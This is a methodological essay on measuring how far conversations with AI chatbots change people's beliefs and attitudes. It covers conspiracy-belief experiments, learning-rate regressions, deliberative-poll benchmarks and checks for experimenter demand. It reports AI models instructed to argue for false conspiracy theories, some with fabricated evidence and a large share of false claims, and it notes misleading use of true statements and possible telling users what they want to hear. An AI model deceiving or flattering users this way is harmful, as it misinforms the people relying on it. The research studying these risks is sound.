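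In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) paid participants for correct answers on a quiz. During the quiz, either an AI model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) or a human paid for successful persuasion argued for a right or a wrong answer. Participants followed the AI more often than the human persuaders in both cases. They earned more when the AI steered them towards right answers and less when it steered them towards wrong ones.

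The losses are the more informative result. Someone who only wanted to be agreeable, or to help the researchers, would have given up money to do it, so the AI probably changed what people thought was correct. This is harder to show in an unpaid survey, where agreeing with the chatbot costs nothing. But quiz takers have little attachment to their answers and good reason to accept help from a partner who seems to know more, so the experiment is weaker evidence about whether an AI can change beliefs that people care about.

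Researchers can't pay people for correct answers about their attitudes, because no level of support for a housing policy is correct. Rewarding a particular answer could lead people to give it whether or not they believed it. Moore and colleagues faced this problem because most of their statements were subjective. In one part of their study, they let participants discuss a real decision of their own, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one. They hoped that people would answer carefully because the question mattered to them.

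Conspiracy beliefs are a difficult intermediate case. Many conspiracy theories are factually false, so researchers could in principle pay participants for rating them correctly. But someone who believes that official sources are lying would expect the researchers to grade answers against those sources. To earn the money, they would report what they think the researchers believe.

### Testing how conspiracy beliefs were measured

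In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo talked with 2,190 people about a conspiracy theory each of them believed and argued against it with evidence suited to their reasons. Belief fell by about 20 percent, and the effect lasted at least two months. Earlier attempts to correct such beliefs had mostly had modest effects, so the result was surprising, and it raised the question of whether asking people about their belief before and after the conversation had contributed to the drop.

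The participants first described a theory in their own words and gave the evidence that had convinced them. An AI model then condensed their account into one sentence, and they rated how confident they were that it was true. This procedure could distort the measured fall in belief in two ways. Writing out the evidence may prompt doubts, or strengthen the belief, before the first rating. The sentence could also combine the theory with the participant's reasons for believing it. For example, a participant might rate the statement "The moon landing was faked, because the flag moved in a vacuum". If the AI explains that a rod held the flag out, that person might lower their rating while still believing that the landing was faked.

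The same three researchers tested both possibilities in *Just the Facts*. Their first experiment had 1,290 American adults, who all began with a rating of at least 50. They had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4, in one of eight randomly assigned versions:

| Version | People | Average fall in belief (points) | Difference from standard version (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conversation | 333 | 10.9 | – |
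| Belief rated before people set out their evidence | 137 | 10.3 | −0.8 (−4.9 to 3.4) |
| Rated sentence leaves out people's evidence | 164 | 13.3 | 2.3 (−1.6 to 6.1) |
| AI told to inform instead of persuade | 127 | 11.6 | 0.6 (−3.7 to 4.9) |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 137 | 13.8 | 2.7 (−1.5 to 6.9) |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 131 | 11.9 | 0.7 (−3.6 to 4.9) |
| People told that the AI would try to persuade them | 132 | 9.1 | −1.8 (−6.1 to 2.5) |
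| AI told not to use facts or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |

(The differences take account of people's first ratings, so they don't exactly match the gaps between the average falls.)

Neither change to the measurement made the effect disappear. When people rated their belief before setting out their evidence, their ratings started at 82.5, close to the 80.5 in the standard version, and fell by almost the same amount. When the sentence they rated left out their evidence, belief fell slightly further, whereas we would expect a smaller drop if people were only conceding a detail.

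These tests give stronger evidence that measurement is not the main explanation than that it contributes nothing. The interval for the changed order extends to −4.9 points, about 45 percent of the standard effect, and the interval for the changed sentence extends to −1.6 points, about 15 percent. The first experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of around 6 or 7 points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The version with the earlier rating also changed two things at once, because the AI wrote the sentence from the person's first answer alone and the sentence was about ten words shorter.

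Removing facts and reasoning produced the largest change. In that version, the AI made about 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with roughly 13 in the others, and relied more on stories and appeals to emotion. The instruction removed evidence, sources and logical argument together, so the result doesn't show which matters most.

The first experiment had no control group that discussed an unrelated topic. The researchers kept only people who had rated their belief at 50 or more, and some of them had probably given a higher rating than usual by chance, so their ratings would tend to fall even without persuasion. A second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, included a control group of 203 who chatted about doctors, firefighters, or cats and dogs. Their belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 1.4 points. Among the 336 who had the standard conversation, it fell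 from 80.5 to 65.9. The estimated treatment effect was 13.1 points, with an interval from 9.7 to 16.5, so regression to the mean explains very little of the drop.

Another 364 people read a single message that the AI had written in response to their reasons. The message lowered belief by 10.3 points relative to the control group, an estimated 79 percent of the effect of a full conversation. The conversation may have lowered belief somewhat more, but the interval for the difference just included zero.

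A larger share of people dropped out of the standard conversation (5.1 percent) than out of the control group (2.4 percent), which could inflate the estimated effect if the AI had failed to convince those who left. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis assuming that nobody who left had changed their mind, and still found an effect of 12.5 points.

Selecting believers also affects how large the result looks in standard deviations. The first ratings all lay between 50 and 100, so they varied less than the second ones. In the first experiment, the standard deviation was 15.6 points before the standard conversation and 24.6 after it. The fall of 10.9 points is therefore 0.70 standard deviations when divided by the first figure and 0.44 when divided by the second. *Just the Facts* divides by the average of the two, which gives 0.54. First ratings usually vary more in the general population,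 so it is better to compare this result with effects measured there in points.

Similar conversations also work soon after an event. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes an experiment that began in July 2024, about a week after a gunman shot at Donald Trump in Pennsylvania. The experiment used Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 and compared a conversation about the shooting with a static text and with a debate about cats and dogs. The conversation about the shooting reduced belief in conspiracy theories about it.

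All of these experiments selected believers, so they can't show how far an AI could increase a conspiracy belief. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) measured this in three experiments with 2,724 Americans, who discussed a theory they were uncertain about. Because their beliefs started near the middle of the scale, they had room to rise or fall, and the AI could raise belief as well as lower it.

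### Asking during the conversation

Ratings taken only before and after a conversation show how much someone's belief changed, but not when. Moore and colleagues built PersuasionTrace, a web platform that collects a new 0–100 rating after every message from the AI. In most of their study, participants had a four-turn conversation with GPT-5.

They sorted 84 of the resulting sequences into two groups by computer. Forty-four people hardly moved, shifting an average of about 4 points towards the AI's side. The other 40 shifted by about 44 points on average, changing a lot early on, then drifting part of the way back and settling. An ordinary before-and-after study would have reported an average of about 23 points for the whole sample, which describes neither group well. The partial return, which such a study would also have missed, suggests that a rating taken after the first message could overstate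 the effect of the whole conversation.

The two types may not be distinct groups, because the sorting method produces as many groups as the researcher requests, even if people vary smoothly from stubborn to easily persuaded. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the grouping depends largely on the overall size of the shift, and that distinguishing finer patterns would take more data.

Repeated questions can also change the conversation being studied. Moore and colleagues warn that participants may settle on an answer because the survey keeps asking for one. Each rating is a small public commitment, so consistency bias has more chances to affect answers than in a study with two ratings. The questions also remind participants that researchers are watching their opinions, and give them time to think about the last message. The questions themselves could therefore cause some of the settling after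 the early movement.

Comparison with a control group that answers the same repeated questions while discussing dogs and cats removes only the effect the questions would have without persuasion. People might also resist a persuasive chatbot more when they have to report on themselves after every message. To test this, researchers could leave the intermediate questions out of a random half of the persuasive conversations and compare the final ratings.

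## Computing how much people learned

A before-and-after rating shows how many points a person moved, but not how much they had to learn. If the true figure is 10, someone who guesses 30 has much more to learn than someone who guesses 12. Economists therefore report a learning rate, the share of the perception gap that people close because they received the information. The gap is the stated figure minus the person's prior belief about it.

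### The learning-rate regression

Haaland and colleagues give this equation for estimating it:

updating = b0 + b1 × (treatment × perception gap) + b2 × treatment + b3 × perception gap + error

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Updating | The person's posterior belief minus their prior belief |
| Treatment | 1 for people who received the figure, 0 for the control group |
| Perception gap | The stated figure minus the prior belief about it |
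| b0 | The average change among control participants whose prior already matched the figure |
| b1 | The learning rate: the extra share of the gap that people close because they received the figure |
| b2 | Any extra change in the treatment group that is the same whatever a person's gap |
| b3 | The share of the gap that the control group closes without the figure |
| Error | The part of each person's change that the other terms don't explain |

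Suppose the true figure is 10 and everyone's prior is 30, so the perception gap is 10 − 30 = −20. People who read the figure move to 18 on average, which closes 12/20 = 0.6 of the gap. The control group answers the question again without seeing the figure and moves to 28, which closes 2/20 = 0.1. With b2 set to zero, the learning rate is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

Typing errors are one reason to subtract the control group's movement. A participant who means 30 but types 300 has a gap of −290. If they type 30 the second time, they seem to have closed 93 percent of the gap, even though they learned nothing. These errors are about equally common in both groups, so they affect b3 but not b1.

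Setting b2 to zero was necessary because everyone in the example had the same prior. The treatment group ended 10 points below the control group, which could equally mean that people closed half of a 20-point gap or that the message lowered everyone's answer by 10 points regardless of their prior. Adding people whose prior is 50 separates the two explanations. Their estimates should fall by 20 points relative to the control group if they learn at a rate of 0.5, but by only 10 if the message just lowers everyone's answers. A real study therefore needs participants whose priors vary, preferably on both sides of the true figure.

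### When the learning rate measures trust in the source

Under certain conditions, b1 is also the weight that a rational person would put on the information. Suppose someone's prior belief follows a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation u, which is larger the less sure they are. They think of the stated figure s as the truth plus a random error with standard deviation v, which is larger the less they trust the source. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for combining a prior belief with new evidence, then says that the most plausible value x is the one that minimises

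(x − m)² / u² + (x − s)² / v²

Setting the derivative to zero and solving for x gives

x = m + w × (s − m), where w = u² / (u² + v²)

The posterior is also a bell curve, so x is its mean. Subtracting m from both sides shows that updating equals w times the perception gap, which makes w the learning rate. The person puts a weight of w on the stated figure and 1 − w on their prior. If u and v are both 10, the learning rate is 0.5. For a more confident person, with u = 5 and v still 10, it is 25/125 = 0.2. A learning rate below 1 doesn't show that people are stubborn, because they may have good reasons to trust what they already believed.

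This reading requires that people's confidence is unrelated to the size of their gap. But those furthest from the truth may also be the least sure. People with large gaps have the most influence on the regression, so b1 would then exceed the weight that a typical person puts on the figure. Haaland and colleagues warn that people may find information less credible if it is very far from what they believed, and they would then close a smaller share of a larger gap. A participant who just repeats the number they read will have a learning rate of 1 whether or not they believe it.

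When these assumptions fail, b1 still describes how much further the treatment group moved for each point of the gap, but it no longer measures how much people trust the source.

### Typical learning rates

The experiments that Haaland and colleagues review found immediate learning rates from close to zero to almost 0.9:

| Belief | Information | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Own future earnings by university subject | Average earnings by subject | 0.08 |
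| Future house price growth | Past house price growth | 0.18 |
| Risk of a recession | One professional forecaster's prediction | 0.32 |
| Inflation over the next year | Average professional forecast | 0.39 |
| Own risk of unemployment in the next recession | Past change in unemployment for similar people | 0.49 |
| US government debt | The true ratio of debt to GDP | 0.62 |
| Inflation (United States) | Statistics such as the current inflation rate | 0.84 |
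| Inflation (Argentina) | Statistics such as the current inflation rate | 0.43 |
| Cost of living in a city | Official statistics | 0.88 |

(Most of the rates that researchers measured again weeks or months later had fallen.)

Low learning rates are common when the information is only indirectly related to the belief. A homeowner can fully accept a figure for past house price growth and still think it is of little use for predicting next year's. Trust in the source also matters. Haaland and colleagues cite evidence that households adjust for bias they perceive in a source, for instance if they expect the government to manipulate its inflation statistics. An evaluator who finds a learning rate of 0.4 for a chatbot should therefore compare it with the rate when another source provides the same fact, not with 1.

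### Why a conversation has no single perception gap

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) counted an average of about 35 claims per conversation in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, an expanded version of their paper on raising conspiracy beliefs. In their first three experiments, 12 or 13 of these were concrete, checkable and relevant to the belief under discussion. Most such claims aren't numbers, so there is no single stated figure to subtract the prior from, and the perception gap used in the regression can't be calculated.

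Treating the end of the rating scale as the stated figure may understate how much people learned. In one of these experiments, people whose belief in a conspiracy theory averaged about 55 out of 100 moved up by 13.6 points after the AI argued for it, which is 30 percent of the distance to 100. But the AI never told them to be 100 percent certain, and someone fully persuaded by a message that the theory is likely might have no reason to go beyond 80.

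One remedy is to have the AI convey a single checkable figure, such as the share of a city's homes that are empty. Participants estimate the figure before and after the conversation, and researchers run the usual regression. It would be useful to have a comparison group read the same figure in one sentence, because the difference in learning rates shows whether conversation makes a fact more convincing. Researchers should check the transcripts to see whether the AI stated the figure and what else it said. They shouldn't drop the conversations where it didn't state the figure, since the people left in the treatment group might then differ from the control group. This design tests only how well an AI teaches a fact, which is a small part of what a persuasive chatbot does.

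A second option is to randomise which of two true figures the AI conveys. Two reputable forecasters may expect rents to rise by 2 percent and by 8 percent. If people who hear the lower forecast end up expecting 4 percent on average and people who hear the higher one expect 7 percent, the average learning rate is

(7 − 4) / (8 − 2) = 0.5

This calculation doesn't require measuring prior beliefs, because random assignment makes them equal on average across groups. As with other active control groups, any general effects of the chat should cancel out. But the design only works for topics with two defensible figures, and it needs a large sample if the figures are close together. For facts with one true value, economists sometimes tell participants the probability that a message is true, such as 75 percent. That gives researchers a precise Bayesian benchmark, but people who use chatbots outside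 an experiment aren't told this probability.

The third option keeps more of the ordinary conversation. Researchers list, say, ten relevant quantities, ask participants to estimate all of them, and randomly choose five for the AI to bring up. The other five show how much estimates change when the AI doesn't mention a quantity. But participants learn from the initial questions which facts to watch for. Learning about one quantity can also change beliefs about another, so the five unmentioned quantities aren't a perfect control. And a person can learn five facts without changing their view of the policy, so it's important to measure that view as well.

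### How people respond to AI advice without a number

Much of what an AI tells people comes without a number or any indication of how reliable it is. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied how people respond to such advice in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (a DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the information). They showed each of 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that the person in each photograph was over 21. Participants then received one of two messages from an "AI Assistant", "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answer. A bonus payment rewarded honest answers both before and after the advice.

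The experiment produced 60,252 pairs of prior and posterior beliefs, and in 78.6 percent of them the participant didn't change their answer. Participants rarely changed their answer when the AI's message matched their belief, but changed it a lot when the message contradicted a firm belief. Those who put the probability at 10 percent or less rose from an average of 2.5 percent to 31.8 percent after seeing the message "Over 21". Those who started between 40 and 50 percent rose by only about 8 points after the same message.

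This is nearly the reverse of what Bayes' rule implies. Half of the participants knew that the AI says "Over 21" for about 83 percent of people over 21, and could work out that it says so for about 30 percent of people under 21. If the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the participant's own, the message should multiply the odds that the person is over 21 by 83/30, or about 2.8. A participant who put the chance at 45 percent should then rise to about 69 percent, and one who put it at 10 percent should rise to about 24 percent. Participants with beliefs in the middle moved much less than Bayes' rule implies, and those with firm beliefs moved more. Participants who knew the AI's accuracy updated much like those who didn't.

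For participants who didn't know how the AI worked, there is no single Bayesian answer because, as Kovach and colleagues point out, almost any revision is rational under some assumption about the AI's reliability for that photograph. The exception is a person who starts at exactly 0 or 100 percent, whom no evidence should move. Yet participants with extreme beliefs moved the most, so many who typed 0 percent probably didn't mean that they were certain. Users of ordinary chatbots usually don't know how often the chatbot is right about the topic at hand either, so an evaluator can't call a 12-point shift too large or too small on Bayesian grounds alone.

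The researchers also compared formulas for predicting the second answer. A distorted version of Bayes' rule captured 42 percent of the predictable variation in the pooled data. A simple weighted average captured 91 percent. After "Over 21", its estimated form was

posterior = 0.70 × prior + 0.30 × 85 percent

This has the same form as the Bayesian learning equation, with a learning rate of 0.30 and a signal that is estimated, at 85 percent, rather than stated. The formula fails for people who already agree with the AI, because it predicts that someone at 95 percent will fall to 92 percent after hearing that they are right. Another rule did about as well with only one estimated number. Under that rule, people move only if the AI contradicts them, and they then close 56 percent of the gap between their belief and 50 percent. But no rule suited everyone. When Kovach and colleagues sorted participants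 into two types, they estimated that about a third were closer to the distorted Bayes' rule.

Persuasion studies should report the share of people who didn't change their beliefs and plot the change in belief against the prior belief. A learning rate of 0.3 could mean that everyone closed 30 percent of the gap, or that 30 percent of people accepted the figure completely and the rest ignored it. The experiment is weaker evidence of how firmly people hold political views, because few participants will have cared about the age of a stranger in a photograph.

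### A large shift can inform or mislead

A learning rate measures movement towards what the AI said, which may be wrong. In the earlier example, a person guesses 30 when the truth is 10. If the AI states the true figure and the learning rate is 0.5, the person moves to 20, and their error falls from 20 points to 10. If the AI falsely says 50, the same learning rate moves them to 40, and their error grows to 30. Evaluators should therefore report the change in people's distance from the truth alongside the learning rate.

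Costello and colleagues tested whether people resist an AI that argues for a false belief. Their four experiments included 3,996 Americans, each unsure about a conspiracy theory that the AI then argued for or against. An automated fact-check rated 91 percent of the theories false and 2 percent true.

In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size was not statistically significant. An evaluator who measured only the size of the shift would have scored both chatbots about the same, although one mostly misled people and the other mostly corrected them. But large shifts were more common in the helpful direction, with 16 percent of people moving at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7 percent when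 it argued for it.

The experiments had no group that chatted about an unrelated topic, so splitting the 25.7-point gap between the two groups into a rise and a fall requires assuming that beliefs would not otherwise have changed. In *Just the Facts*, beliefs in the off-topic group fell by 1.4 points, which suggests that this assumption is roughly right.

Standard GPT-4o produced similar results in the second experiment, with a rise in belief of 11.9 points and a fall of 12.9. In the third, Costello and colleagues told the same model to use only accurate arguments. The rise shrank to 4.6 points, while the fall stayed about the same at 11.0. The rise was smaller partly because the AI didn't argue for the theory in about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to, and belief fell by 14.4 points in those. But even when the AI did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64 percent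 as large as it was without the instruction.

An AI can also mislead people with true statements, for example by leaving out context. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for the theory still raised belief in it by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the three experiments. Researchers therefore have to check the conclusions people drew, as well as each claim, to establish that a conversation left people better informed.

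In the fourth experiment, four newer models had permission to invent evidence. The table shows what happened when their instructions were to argue for the conspiracy theory:

| Model | Conversations in which it did so | Share of its claims that were false | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
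| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory instead, so a study that reported only the size of the change, without its direction, would have made it look almost as persuasive as Gemini 3 Pro. Among the three models that followed the instruction, Claude had the largest effect and the smallest share of false claims, so a larger share of false claims didn't mean more persuasion.

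After the first experiment, the people who had heard arguments for the theory had a second conversation, in which the AI told them it had misled them and rebutted its false claims. Their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the experiment. Some of that drop may come from the announcement itself, which made clear what participants were now supposed to think.

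### Judging influence when no answer is correct

Researchers can't measure how far someone's view of a policy such as ranked-choice voting is from the truth. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose using the opinion changes in a deliberative poll as the standard instead. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens states its views, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts and then states its views again. People who disagree about a policy may still agree that this is a fair way to change one's mind.

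The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls, on subjects including taxes, energy, voting rules and chatbots. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six AI models. Three quarters discussed one of the topics, and the rest talked about travel. The researchers did not instruct the models to persuade anyone. For each proposal, they compared the average change in opinion after the AI conversations with the average change in the original poll.

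The two sets of changes tended to go in the same direction. The association was statistically significant for the questions about American politics and those about chatbots, and there was no sign of it in the group that talked about travel. The six models had similar effects on opinion. But the gap between Democrats and Republicans hardly changed after the AI conversations (+0.03 points on a 0–10 scale), whereas it shrank by 0.31 points in the original polls. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear more than political opponents do, but they didn't test this.

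A positive association is a fairly weak test. A chatbot could pass it while moving people much too far on every proposal, or while badly misleading them on a few. The experiment also didn't include a chatbot instructed to manipulate people, so it doesn't show whether the benchmark would detect one. Deliberative polls have weaknesses too, since somebody has to choose the experts and the briefing material. Their results also go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration.

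They also advise developers against training models to match the polls. A model might learn to produce the same changes by worse means, and a chatbot with better information could rightly move people in a different direction from the poll. The Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* also warns against rewarding models for leaving opinions unchanged, because such a model might prevent users from changing their minds even when they want to.

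### From a change in belief to a change in attitude

To test whether a belief affects an attitude, researchers can randomly assign information that changes the belief. Economists call this information an instrument for the belief. Comparing people who already hold different beliefs isn't enough, because those who think a country has many immigrants may also be older or watch different news, and either could explain their views on immigration policy. Randomly assigned information changes the belief for reasons unrelated to age or news habits.

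The simplest calculation divides one treatment effect by another:

effect of the belief = treatment effect on the attitude / treatment effect on the belief

In the worked example, the figure lowered people's estimates by 10 points relative to the control group. If it also raised support for a policy by 4 points, each one-point fall in the estimate raised support by 0.4 points. Using this approach, Roth and Wohlfart found that people who think a recession is 10 percentage points more likely plan consumption growth that is 13 percent of a standard deviation lower.

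The result describes some people more than others, since those who ignore the information can't contribute to it. Balla-Elliott (2023), in *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments*, shows that the usual methods weight people by how much they update. Suppose that half of a sample has a learning rate of 0.2 and an effect of 3 points of support per point of belief, while the other half has a learning rate of 0.8 and an effect of 1. The average effect is 2, but if everyone could receive the same two figures, the calculation gives

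(0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) / (0.2 + 0.8) = 1.4

This pattern is plausible because people have often already informed themselves when a belief matters to them. In five of the six published studies that Balla-Elliott reanalysed, the average effect was larger than the standard estimate, and in two it was more than twice as large.

Reusing the full learning-rate equation to predict beliefs can cause a worse problem. If b1 is 0.5 and b2 is −2, the equation predicts that the figure will lower the estimate of someone whose prior was 2 points too low, although the figure should raise that estimate. The calculation then gives that person a negative weight. Vilfort and Zhang (2023), in *Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments*, advise against such specifications. One alternative is to use only treatment × perception gap as the instrument and control for the gap. When Vilfort and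 Zhang reanalysed one published study without the negative weights, the estimates for three outcomes were a third to two thirds as large.

All of these methods also require that the information affects the attitude only by changing the belief in question. Even a single figure can affect the attitude in other ways. Haaland and colleagues cite an experiment in which information about inflation also changed people's expectations of economic growth. Being corrected may also provoke an emotional reaction that affects the attitude directly.

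A persuasive conversation almost certainly violates the assumption that it changes attitudes only through the measured belief. Suppose a chatbot lowers people's estimate of the immigrant share by 10 points, which raises support for a policy by 4 points. It also convinces them that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits, which raises support by another 6 points. Dividing the total increase of 10 by the change in the estimate gives an effect of 1 point of support per point of belief, two and a half times the true effect of 0.4. In the first conspiracy experiment, the conversations also changed belief in theories they hadn't covered and raised trust in AI. Measuring more beliefs helps reveal the problem but doesn't solve it. Vilfort and Zhang note that the standard method generally has no clear causal interpretation when several beliefs change at once.

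The exception is a design in which the other beliefs change equally in both groups. Randomising which of two true figures the AI conveys comes closest, if the rest of the conversation stays the same. But participants may react differently to the two figures, and the chatbot may then make different arguments, so researchers should compare the transcripts and ask both groups about the other beliefs. If those beliefs differ, researchers can still report the conversation's effect on each belief and on the attitude, without attributing the change in attitude to any one belief.

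## Checking whether participants answer to please the researcher

Learning rates and treatment effects measure changes in people's answers, but people can change their answers without changing their beliefs. One possible cause is an experimenter demand effect.

### How the wish to please biases a result

A demand effect occurs when a participant guesses what the researchers hope to find and acts on that guess. Someone who has no idea what the researchers want, or doesn't care, answers as they would have anyway. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2017) lists possible motives for helping the researchers, including altruism, a wish to conform, a wish to contribute to science and the hope of something in return.

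Demand biases a treatment effect only if it differs between the groups:

measured effect = true effect + demand in the treatment group − demand in the control group

If people in both groups add 3 points to their answers to please the researcher, the difference between the groups stays the same. De Quidt and colleagues give an example in which the bias doesn't cancel, using a game where a participant divides $10 with a stranger. Suppose people would sincerely give $4 whether or not the stranger knows about the choice. If the stranger knows, participants think the researchers want generosity and give $5. If the stranger doesn't know, they think the researchers want selfishness and give nothing. The experiment shows a $5 difference, although the true effect is zero.

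When a study compares a persuasive chatbot with an off-topic chat, the two groups may differ in how much they answer to please the researcher. The treatment group has heard one side of an argument for ten minutes, so participants who want to be helpful can easily guess that they should give a higher rating. People who chatted about dogs have little reason to think the researchers prefer any particular answer.

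The bias can also go the other way. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) points out that some participants may deliberately act against what they think the researchers want, and others may be indifferent. Someone who dislikes looking easily led might repeat their first rating even though the chatbot changed their mind, and the study would then understate persuasion. Participants who recognise that the chatbot is meant to persuade them also may not know what the researchers want. They could reasonably suppose that the researchers hope people will resist.

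Demand effects are less likely to bias comparisons between two persuasive treatments. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI and the human debaters argued for the same policies, and participants didn't know which kind of partner they had. Demand effects should have been similar in both groups, so they are less likely to explain the AI's lead over the debaters than its effect relative to an off-topic chat. They could still contribute to that lead if the AI's longer messages made the study's purpose more obvious.

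### Demand treatments

De Quidt and colleagues propose measuring how far answers move when researchers openly state what they expect. They call these randomised statements demand treatments. In the weak version, the researchers say they "expect that participants who are shown these instructions" will do more, or less, of something than they normally would. In the strong version, they say that participants "will do us a favor" by doing more, or less, of it.

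For a chatbot study, the statement could come after the conversation and just before the final rating, so that it can't change what people write to the chatbot. Suppose the researchers randomly tell some people in each group that they expect higher ratings, tell others that they expect lower ones, and say nothing to the rest. The average final ratings might be:

| Statement before the final rating | Treatment group | Control group |
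|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 50 |
| "We expect higher ratings" | 64 | 51 |
| "We expect lower ratings" | 60 | 49 |

Without any statement, the effect is 62 − 50 = 12 points. If the statements are at least as powerful as whatever participants had guessed for themselves, the treatment group's sincere average lies between 60 and 64, and the control group's between 49 and 51. The smallest effect consistent with these ranges combines the lowest treatment average with the highest control average, and the largest effect does the reverse:

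lower bound = 60 − 51 = 9

upper bound = 64 − 49 = 15

Demand could therefore account for at most 3 of the 12 points. These bounds also have sampling error. With a standard error of 0.95 points, the 95 percent confidence interval around the lower bound would run from about 7 to 11 points.

The full design needs six groups instead of two. A researcher who worries only about overstating persuasion can get the lower bound from two extra groups, the treated participants who hear "lower" and the control participants who hear "higher".

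#### When the bounds are valid

The method requires that asking for higher or lower answers doesn't, on average, move them in the opposite direction. Researchers can check this by comparing answers with those of groups that received no demand statement. De Quidt and colleagues also tested it by having 1,002 people play a game once normally and once after a strong demand statement. About 65 percent moved in the requested direction, 30 percent didn't move, and only about 5 percent moved in the opposite direction. On average, answers moved about as much as when different people received different statements. A chatbot study could therefore add a demand statement and one more rating at the end without recruiting more people, although some participants might repeat their previous answer to look consistent.

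The statement must also be at least as informative as the clues that participants had already picked up. This is harder to guarantee when a chatbot has been arguing for one side. In de Quidt and colleagues' model, a participant begins with no idea what the researchers want. The study itself gives a true signal with probability p and otherwise only noise, and the demand statement gives a true signal with probability q. If the study suggests that the researchers want a high answer and the statement asks for a low one, the participant's belief becomes

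(p − q) / (1 − pq)

where +1 means certainty that the researchers want a high answer and −1 means certainty that they want a low one. Suppose the conversation is a strong clue, with p = 0.8, and the statement is weak, with q = 0.5. The result is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, so the participant still thinks that the researchers want a high answer. The rating of 60 in the table would then still contain some demand, and 9 would not be a true lower bound. With a stronger statement, q = 0.9, the result is −0.1/0.28, or about −0.36, and the bound holds.

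Researchers can look for this failure by asking people afterwards which answer they think the researchers wanted. In the experiments by de Quidt and colleagues, even the weak statements changed people's guesses. In a game about sharing a dollar, 54 percent of people thought the researchers wanted large gifts after reading that they expected more giving. Among people who read the opposite, 23 percent thought so. But that game gives fewer clues about what the researchers want than a one-sided conversation does. If most people in a chatbot study still think the researchers wanted agreement after reading "we expect lower ratings", the study needs stronger wording.

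Finally, the statement must not change what people sincerely think. Participants who read "We expect lower ratings" learn what the researchers expect, but reading "The chatbot's claims were unreliable" would also give them a reason to revise their opinion of the policy.

#### How sensitive people are

De Quidt and colleagues tested the method on about 19,000 people and 11 standard economic tasks. The gap between people who received a positive statement and those who received a negative one was:

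- 0.25 to 1 standard deviation with the strong wording
- at most about 0.25 standard deviations with the weak wording, and under 0.1 in several tasks.

The choice of wording can therefore determine whether the lower bound on an effect stays above zero. For the 12-point chatbot effect, suppose that ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and that answers without a statement fall halfway between the other two. A sensitivity of 0.2 standard deviations in both groups gives a lower bound of 7 points. A sensitivity of 0.6, in the middle of the range for strong wording, gives a lower bound of −3, so the chatbot might not have persuaded anyone.

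The same thing happened in a task where people pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes. Paying them one cent per 100 points raised their scores by 541 points. In the appendix to the published article, de Quidt and colleagues put the bounds on this effect at 530 to 588 points with the weak wording and at 177 to 949 with the strong wording. Pay clearly increased effort with both wordings, but the size of the increase is very uncertain with the strong one. Researchers rarely ask participants for a favour in ordinary studies, so the strong bounds are probably too wide for most of them.

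People responded about as much to the statements when they played for real money as when their choices were hypothetical. The representative US panel and the workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, also responded about equally. Women responded more than men, and there was some evidence that attentive participants responded more than inattentive ones.

### When researchers reveal the hypothesis

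Mummolo and Peterson tested whether demand affects political survey experiments, in five surveys with more than 12,000 people. They repeated five well-known designs:

| Experiment | What varied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| White supremacist rally | Whether a news article stressed free speech | Willingness to allow the rally |
| Partisan news | Which outlet offered a story | Choice of story |
| War and democracy | Whether a country developing nuclear weapons was a democracy | Support for attacking it |
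| Welfare | Whether a claimant seemed unlucky or lazy | Support for restricting welfare |
| Job application | Whether the applicant's name was stereotypically white or Black | Willingness to offer an interview |

Before each experiment, Mummolo and Peterson randomly assigned participants to receive a hint about its purpose, a plain statement of the hypothesis, or no information. In one survey, some participants read that the researchers expected a positive effect, and others read that they expected a negative one. The researchers then compared the treatment effects among participants who did and didn't receive this information. If participants wanted to help the researchers, knowing the hypothesis should have made the effect larger.

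Telling participants the hypothesis generally didn't make them more likely to confirm it. In the one borderline result, people who knew the hypothesis were less likely to confirm it, and this didn't recur in a second survey. Participants had taken in at least some of the information. Without it, 33 percent picked the correct hypothesis from a list of six or seven, and in the first survey a plain statement of the hypothesis raised that share by 14 to 19 percentage points. But many people still chose wrongly a few minutes after reading the answer, which suggests that they weren't paying much attention.

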